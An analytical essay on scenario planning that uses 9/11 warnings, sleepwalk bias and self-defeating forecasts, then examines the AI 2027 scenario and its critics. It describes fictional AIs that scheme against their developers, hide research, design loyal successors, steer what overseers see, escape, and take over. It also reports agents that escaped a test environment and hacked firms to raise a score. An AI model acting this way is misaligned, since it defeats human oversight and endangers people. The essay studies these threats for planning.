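The strict approach can also exclude disasters that do happen. The 9/11 Commission describes a proposed military exercise at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. The planners put the idea aside early because they thought it would distract from the main subject, a war in Korea, and was "too unrealistic". On 11 September hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon, though it had taken off inside the United States.

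In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged a suicide hijacking unlikely. They reasoned that al-Qaeda would want to negotiate the release of prisoners, which a suicide hijacking would not allow. The argument was coherent, but it depended on a false assumption about what the group wanted.

Planners call an unlikely event with a large effect a wild card, and a lasting break with past trends a discontinuity. A wild card may cause a discontinuity, as the September 11 attacks did for airport security, or it may pass without changing much. In *Writing on the Wall*, a doctoral thesis on scenarios in times of discontinuity, Van Notten (2005) treats the attacks as a symbol of a wider feeling that the world no longer changes smoothly.

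*Global Discontinuity* argues that global scenario studies still put too much emphasis on continuity. This is because researchers tend to believe that change is gradual, hesitate to publish anything that sounds alarming, and prefer developments they can model. Many also work closely with policymakers. None of these reasons is evidence that sudden change is rare. The paper's remedies include involving a wider range of people and using methods designed to find discontinuities.

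The British economist G. L. S. Shackle offers a theoretical reason to include extreme futures. He proposed judging a possible event by how surprised a person would be if it happened, rather than by its probability. Probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so a planner who adds a new possibility to a complete list has to take some probability from the others. Surprise has no fixed total, so several rival futures can each be completely unsurprising, and adding a strange one doesn't make the others more surprising. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, uses this to defend planners' preference for plausibility over probability and their interest in extreme outcomes.

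But surprise also depends on what people already believe. Most AI researchers in the 2024 survey would probably have been astonished to see AI solve a Millennium Prize problem within two years. So a panel that rejected the most surprising scenarios would have made the same mistake as one that rejected the least probable.

Including a surprise doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it either. In 1998 Clarke led a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighter planes but would need the president's orders on when to shoot, and they had no procedure for getting them. The participants reached no clear solution. A planner who includes an unlikely scenario should therefore also arrange for someone to fix the problems it reveals.

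### Screening only for contradictions

One compromise is to remove scenarios that contradict themselves and keep the rest, however unlikely they seem. The Pentagon exercise would have passed this test, because a hijacked airliner hitting a building involves no contradiction. A scenario in which AI solves famous mathematical problems by 2026 would also have passed.

This works only if planners separate real contradictions from conflicts with their own assumptions. An FAA analyst might have called a suicide hijacking inconsistent with al-Qaeda's goals when it was inconsistent only with the goals the analyst assumed al-Qaeda had. Similarly, someone might reject a future in which AI makes scientific breakthroughs but remains too unreliable for office work. Both can be true, because a proof checker can catch an AI's errors in mathematics, while nobody would catch its errors in an email to a customer.

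The disadvantage is that so many scenarios pass, including all eight combinations in the first section's table. Planners then need another way to choose, such as a measure of diversity or a test of where a policy fails. If they simply ask a panel to pick the best five, the panel's judgement about plausibility will again influence the selection, without anyone having to defend it.

### A place for a rejected scenario

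Planners can also screen scenarios as usual but reserve one place for a scenario that the panel has rejected. The panel shouldn't fill that place by majority vote, because the majority has already turned down every candidate. A dissenting member could choose, or the planners could take the rejected scenario in which their current policy would do worst.

One good reason to reserve a place for a rejected scenario is that at least one of those rejected may well happen, even if the panel is right that each is unlikely. Suppose a panel rejects 20 scenarios, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. A single reserved place covers only one of the 20, so it offers little protection against the group. Its main benefit is practice, because officials find out how fast they can change a plan when something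 they had dismissed occurs.

The Government Office for Science treats surprises separately from its set of scenarios. It suggests testing plans against three types of shock: the failure of a policy that people expected to work, the end of a trend they expected to continue, and an event they didn't expect. Its examples include safety checks that fail because nobody can evaluate a general AI system in all its uses, and big technology companies that fall behind the leading AI developers.

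Shocks damage a set's credibility less than full scenarios do, because readers don't have to believe in them, but they are also easier to ignore. Each example is only a sentence long, while a full scenario lets officials work through the effects on jobs, security and relations between countries. A department that ignored the superintelligence shock in 2023 would have had three years less to prepare for *Take-Off*, the 2026 scenario that comes close to it.

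### Asking what would have to be true

A more informative question than "Is this plausible?" is what would have to be true for it to happen. The office does this for its scenarios with high adoption and many job losses. It lists at least seven conditions:

- companies build computing infrastructure faster
- training continues to become more efficient
- AI becomes much cheaper than employing a person for the same job
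- regulation, redistribution or public opposition doesn't prevent these changes
- firms have strong economic reasons to adopt AI
- the UK keeps its access to the best models
- organisations and workers change their habits enough to use AI well

A reader who doubts one of these scenarios can now say which condition seems wrong, and officials can watch the conditions over time. The 9/11 Commission describes a similar method that American intelligence agencies developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagined how a surprise attack might begin, identified signs that would reveal it, collected information about those signs, and prepared defences. The commission found no evidence that the agencies regularly used this method before 2001, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

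The question has to apply to every scenario, because a long list of conditions makes a future look unlikely. A slow scenario could easily seem more plausible just because nobody had written down what it required. For AI to remain unable to drive breakthroughs until 2030, its difficulty with original ideas would have had to last four more years, even in fields where computers can check the answers. In June 2026 the office noted early signs that this difficulty was easing. Someone who had compared those signs with what the slow scenario required might have raised the lower bound.

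### Recording why each scenario was dropped

Planners using any method can record what they rejected, why, and what would make them reconsider. The examples below are invented, but both reasons for rejection come from the cases above.

| Rejected scenario | Reason | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030 | The median researcher in the 2024 survey expects this in about 2054 | AI makes progress on a related problem with little help |
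| A hijacked airliner hits the Pentagon | Too unrealistic | A terrorist group discusses using an aircraft as a weapon |

Anthropic's August result would have met the condition in the first row a month before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The condition in the second row was met years before the attack, when a captured terrorist told Philippine authorities in early 1995 that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. Planners who had to fill in the last column might have looked for such reports before they rejected the scenario.

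Computer scientists already do something similar with assumptions they cannot prove. *Edit distance cannot be computed in strongly subquadratic time (unless SETH is false)*, one of the papers Anthropic cites, names its assumption in the title. SETH is a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the 3-SAT algorithm disproves both, so anyone who reads the title can see that the result has lost its support. Scenario sets usually give readers no such clue about the futures they leave out.

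A record of why planners dropped a future doesn't show that future to a minister, so it can't replace a reserved place in the set. But it takes little time to write. In 2023 the Government Office for Science reduced 32 combinations to five. At five minutes each, writing down why it had dropped the other 27 would have taken two and a quarter hours. With 15,625 combinations, planners would have to record the rule that removed each group, but that would still let someone reverse the decision when the reason for it no longer holds.

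## Whether people react: AI 2027 and its critics

Planners can also misjudge a scenario by misjudging how the people in it would react. Anyone who writes about a disaster has to explain why nobody prevents it, which is a tempting step to skip. Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming, and calls this sleepwalk bias.

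One of the examples is Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Another is the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers spent years fixing the software, and little went wrong.

Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people often phrase warnings as predictions. "The river will flood the town" may mean "the river will flood the town unless someone raises the dike", and the speaker may not have decided which. The shorter version also frightens people more, because people expect that somebody will probably act, and few worry about a disaster that happens only if nobody does.

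The claim is about averages, and Schubert accepts that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters. Researchers who study threats to human survival may have corrected for the bias already, or even overcorrected. Schubert also warns against working less on these threats, because optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too. A later addition to the post lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

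1. The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it.
3. People can see it coming but care more about immediate concerns.
4. The parties are in conflict, or each waits for the others to bear the cost.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Readers of the post offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. One commenter made the more basic objection that finding out whether the bias exists would require collecting a representative sample of warnings and seeing what happened. Neither Schubert's examples nor the counterexamples are a sample of that kind.

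Collecting one would be hard, because a warning can fail to come true for several reasons. People may have prevented the disaster, the danger may never have been real, or everyone may have been lucky. Another commenter doubts that the peaceful end of the Cold War shows people avoiding a disaster, given how close the world came to a nuclear launch. Suppose a researcher finds 100 old warnings, 90 of which did not come true. If people's efforts explain 60 of the 90, forecasters badly underestimated people, but if they explain only 10, forecasters mostly overestimated the dangers. Until someone does this work, sleepwalk bias is a good reason to check how a scenario treats people's responses, but it doesn't justify marking down every scenario that ends badly.

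### Predictions that defeat themselves

A forecast can also change the event it describes. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists, whose warnings have led governments and investors to fund green technology. As a result, the worst outcomes they warned about will probably not happen.

Suppose the chance of some disaster is 60 per cent minus half of whatever figure forecasters publish, because higher figures make people try harder to prevent it. If they publish 60 per cent, the chance falls to 30 per cent. If they publish zero, it stays at 60 per cent. Both forecasts are wrong, but a commenter on the post points out that some figure usually remains true after publication. Here it is 40 per cent, since half of 40 is 20 and 60 − 20 = 40.

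There may be no such figure if people's response is all or nothing. Suppose a government acts only on forecasts of 50 per cent or more, and acting cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 10 per cent. Every forecast is then wrong, because any forecast of 50 per cent or more makes the true chance 10 per cent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80.

The post's remedy is to make conditional predictions, such as 80 per cent if the government does nothing and 10 per cent if it acts. Both can be accurate, and the gap between them shows how much the government's decision matters. Conditional predictions also help explain disagreements, since two people who put the risk from AI at 10 and 80 per cent may agree about the technology and disagree only about how governments will respond.

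A scenario with two endings can serve the same purpose if it shows which decision determines the ending. *AI 2027* has this form, and it reached people who make such decisions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

### Two votes in October 2027

*AI 2027*, a story by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. People in it react a good deal. In July 2027 the other American AI companies push for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but it already has the President's support. The White House pays for job training, tightens controls on chip exports and asks a few officials to plan for an AI that escapes control. China wants an arms control treaty but makes no progress with American diplomats.

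In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20 per cent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 to continue in the Race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the Slowdown ending, so the endings differ by only two people's votes.

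| Actor | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Makes quick fixes and lets Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5 | Brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds AI whose reasoning people can read |
| US government | Refuses China's offer of a pause and gives Agent-5 a growing role in the military | Closes the other companies' projects, sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and signs a treaty with China in 2028 |
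| Chinese government | Offers major concessions for a pause, then joins an arms build-up | Considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, then signs the treaty |
| Other US AI companies | Hardly appear | Accept the takeover in return for a place in the project |
| American public | Mostly supports talks with China, then grows content as AI brings wealth and new medicines | Wants AI to stop, makes it the main issue of the 2028 election, then relaxes after the treaty |

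In the Race ending, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor that serves their own goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the Slowdown ending, people survive and become rich, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI and may never give up that control.

The AI Futures Project gives a reason for most of the failures to act in the Race ending, so the ending is not a simple case of sleepwalk bias. Four of Schubert's five conditions hold: years of progress happen in weeks, the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, the US and China are in a race, and the technical fixes don't work. Schubert's third condition does not hold, because the public cares a great deal about AI. A critic therefore has to argue that the other four conditions won't arise, or that people would overcome them.

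American leaders also get more than one chance, but the number of chances matters less than whether anything could still change their minds. After the vote, they could still accept China's offer, keep Agent-5 out of government, or keep it out of the military. If the vote and these three later decisions each had an independent 70 per cent chance of going wrong, all four would go wrong only 24 per cent of the time. But leaders who trust the AI in October will probably trust it in December, especially once it has become their adviser. If that trust settles all four decisions, the chance that they all go wrong stays close to 70 per cent.

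### Buterin: defenders get the technology too

Most critics of *AI 2027* have attacked its dates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also expects slower progress, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he mainly objects to what happens in the story once superhuman AI exists. He argues that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves, even though the story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In his view, if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

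Buterin applies this to the biological attack. He estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so this would leave at most one new infection per patient, and the outbreak would stop growing. Sensors that read genetic material in the air could also detect a new virus while it was still spreading unnoticed.

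Buterin says that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with these defences. He wants them to act as a deterrent. An AI that already has a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to stop it from trying. He also admits that the arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

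The defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- It doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way and is more hopeful about the other two than most people are. Software developers with access to strong AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. People could also use a personal AI, loyal only to them, to check what a more persuasive system tells them. He still wants to slow down the development of superintelligence, but he thinks helping one company or country get far ahead is dangerous because it removes everyone else's means of defence.

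### Kokotajlo: nobody is left to build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that power is too concentrated by 2030 for this to work. He imagines the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, after which nearly all new technology comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs. Both AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They can produce cures for cancer and still withhold or sabotage any defence that would get in their way.

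A trustworthy rival AI is unlikely to appear in time. Kokotajlo expects making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, and an AI six months behind would probably lose. Good local defences might not help either. Even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

This is a strong answer, but part of it is missing from the scenario. Kokotajlo says that, as far as he recalls, the text doesn't specify what happens to the other companies, and that the Race ending doesn't really discuss it. Readers of *AI 2027* therefore can't judge the step that his defence against Buterin depends on. Kokotajlo also accepts that real events would be messier than the story, that slower progress would leave more time for defences, and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous.

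In the comments, the researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag might not matter much, because even a superhuman AI would need years to build factories and weapons on a large scale. He also doubted that an AI could withhold defences without being detected. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the employees would have evidence that it was holding back.

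Kokotajlo replied by comparing Agent-5 to OpenAI. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, he argued, and experts could easily list reforms that would prevent it. OpenAI isn't making most of them, but this hasn't convinced the public that the company is evil, because each omission has an innocent explanation. Agent-5 could likewise fund many impressive defence projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

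Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few non-profits can't move OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together could. Kokotajlo conceded that if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5, the situation would be different. He had imagined that the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees had doubts. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort he described.

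By the end, Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed less about technology than about whether people inside the company would become suspicious in time. Buterin has shown that defences could exist, and Kokotajlo has given good reasons why nobody might build them. History offers some support for Kokotajlo, because defences often arrive only after the first harm. For example, chatbots can encourage delusions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, asked why no company had built an AI to talk people out of them before they became a problem. In the Race ending, the first obvious harm is the attack that wipes out humanity, so a defence built afterwards would be too late.

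Kokotajlo challenged both critics to write their own branch of the story, showing who builds the defences and when. This is a fair demand, because the claim that people would react can be as vague as the claim that nobody would. Writing out either claim as a few pages of dated events would expose its weak steps.

### Is the happy ending too hopeful?

Other readers think *AI 2027* expects too much of people. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, one writer considers the Race ending realistic but finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the Slowdown ending. The essay presents the writer's opinion, not the institute's.

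Some of the doubts concern politicians. The writer expects Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to treat a disobedient AI like a disobedient employee and demand better supervision, when the problem requires a different kind of AI. If one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both did, people who wanted faster progress would take the models elsewhere. In the story, the committee gives both political parties equal access to its AI during the 2028 election, but the writer expects a bitter fight that could destroy any cooperation with China.

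Another doubt concerns Agent-4, which in the Slowdown ending stays in its data centre until the committee has enough evidence to shut it down. The MIRI writer thinks an AI this capable would have read *AI 2027*, seen the danger and escaped as a precaution. Several countries might then offer to host it in return for its help.

The AI Futures Project accepts part of this criticism. In its notes, it calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic and says the ending is not a plan to aim for. The criticism still matters for anyone who uses the two endings as a set. If the good ending requires several unlikely reactions, readers may conclude that one vote is enough to save the world, when the scenario needs a long series of sensible decisions after the vote.

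### What people did in 2026

The events of October 2027 are still in the future, but people have already had to respond to some of the problems in the story. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The MIRI writer was right that AI systems would try to escape, but too pessimistic in predicting that basically only safety researchers would care.

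A week later, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200 the next day. Many of the people asking for help in the letter worked at the companies in the lead, whereas in *AI 2027* the companies that ask for a slowdown are losing.

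They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't yet ask for the slowdown itself. Their letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, explains that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but it gains by continuing, whatever the others do. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately agree on a common framework for pacing.

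Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in safety tests. This is the kind of decision that OpenBrain's leaders fail to make in the Race ending. OpenAI gave up less than OpenBrain would have, though, because it could release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

That month Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under it, governments could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. The story shows why such a rule would have to cover more than one country. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain in October 2027, so making only American companies wait 60 to 90 days would use up their lead.

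Governments show less sign of agreeing to anything of the kind. Bloomberg reported in November that President Trump had told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security the same month, but neither the US nor China did. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

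So people noticed the danger, and some of them acted on it. This counts against any scenario in which companies and the public ignore every warning until it is too late. But the two responses that changed what a company did, the training pause and the shelved model, were decisions OpenAI could make and reverse alone. Most of the rest were requests and proposals. By early December, none of these responses bound a company whose rivals kept going, so Schubert's fourth condition still held. A scenario in which many people are alarmed but reach no agreement fits the evidence of 2026 better than one in which they ignore the danger or one in which they quickly cooperate.

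We also can't tell from the evidence how much *AI 2027* itself contributed. Its authors have since become open advocates, and in Axios' *First look* (2026) they recommend an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. If such a deal prevents the Race ending, critics may say the forecast was wrong, while the authors may say the warning worked. Deciding between these claims would require a conditional version of the prediction, stated in advance.

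### Leaving a response out on purpose

Leaving people's reactions out of a scenario isn't always a mistake. The UK government's AI scenarios deliberately exclude new British policy, so they work as conditional predictions, and the Government Office for Science usually words them that way. For example, one of its main findings is that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention".

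*Transformation Economy* assumes that the government does nothing new about job losses, though any real government would. This assumption can easily get lost. An official who tells a minister that mass unemployment is coming, but forgets to mention the assumption, turns a warning into a prediction, as Schubert describes.

A set of scenarios can reasonably leave out an actor's response if that actor is the one who will use the set. Scenarios for a minister should leave the British government's response open, because the minister can decide it. An insurance company can't decide government policy, so it should add the likely policies before using the same five scenarios. Otherwise it will plan for a country in which Parliament never passes another law about AI.

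A scenario that leaves out one actor also has to show the others behaving normally, which is difficult when their behaviour depends on the missing one. The Government Office for Science notes that public trust could become one of the most important influences on AI adoption, particularly if it leads to major government intervention, but it treats such intervention as out of scope. In *Slow Burn*, populist parties campaign against AI. The scenario can include the campaign and its effect on cautious employers, but not the laws those parties would pass if they won.

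*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, uses the same device in reverse. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by an *AI 2027* co-author, explains that in the scenario America makes only good decisions, while all other countries have to behave believably. China agrees to a joint slowdown because it shares some of America's fears and because an enforced tie would suit it when it is losing the race. The two governments don't have to trust each other, because inspectors locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and the authors calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

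This is a reasonable way to find out what the US could achieve if it tried, but it gives no evidence about whether the US will try, which was the more doubtful part in 2026.

### A test for each actor

Critics of *AI 2027* said that actors react too little in one ending and too much in the other. Planners can check for both faults by listing what each actor sees, wants and can do at each turning point, then comparing the list with what the actor does in the story. This is worth doing because a single reaction can change the outcome, as it did in the worked cross-impact matrix earlier. The table applies the test to the Race ending in October and November 2027. Some of the options in the fourth column don't appear in the story.

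| Actor | Sees | Wants | Can do | Does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | Circumstantial evidence against Agent-4, and a rival two months behind | To keep both the lead and control | Stop using Agent-4 | Continues, with quick fixes |
| Worried researchers | The same evidence, in more detail | To shut Agent-4 down | Brief the committee, resign, go to the press again | Brief the committee and write memos |
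| Chinese government | A growing American lead, and its own experts' warnings | A pause | Offer concessions, or threaten Taiwan's chip factories | Offers concessions, then joins the arms build-up |
| Other US companies | A leaked memo and a rival they can't match | To slow OpenBrain | Support Congress, or merge | Hardly appear |
| Allied governments | Newspaper reports and older models | A pause | Hold summits, or stop selling equipment to chip factories | Hold summits |
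| Agent-4 | A debate about shutting it down | To keep operating and gain influence | Hide its research, or try to escape | Hides its research and designs a loyal successor |

If an actor sees a danger, wants to stop it and has the means, but does nothing effective, the writer should explain why. The committee's reason is that stopping might give China the lead. The scenario needs to explain more fully why China's leaders don't use force in the Race ending after the President turns them down. They fear that American AI could overthrow them, and in the Slowdown ending they consider going to war over a slowdown. The other American companies also need at least a paragraph, since Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin depends on their disappearance.

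The opposite fault is an actor who responds without seeing the danger, or who does something beyond its power. The MIRI writer's doubts about Trump and Xi are an example. To answer them, the Slowdown ending would have to specify what evidence each leader sees and why it convinces someone who knows little about AI. The last row covers the same writer's other complaint. Agent-4 sees that it may be shut down and might be able to escape, so the story needs a better reason why it stays.

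The list has to be redone at every turning point because the answers change. By December 2027 the committee still wants to keep control and could still switch Agent-5 off, but it sees only the evidence that Agent-5 arranges for it to see. That explains its inaction better than stupidity or greed would. A response could come from evidence that Agent-5 had not prepared, such as Davidson's list of 50 defences from human experts.

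One person filling in the whole table tends to give every actor the motives the plot requires, so it is better to have a different person play each actor. The AI Futures Project ran many such exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and the MIRI writer encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how they ended. If most groups chose to slow down, the Race ending would need a stronger justification. The players' choices would still be an imperfect guide to real decisions, since players have usually heard the warnings already and lose nothing by stopping.
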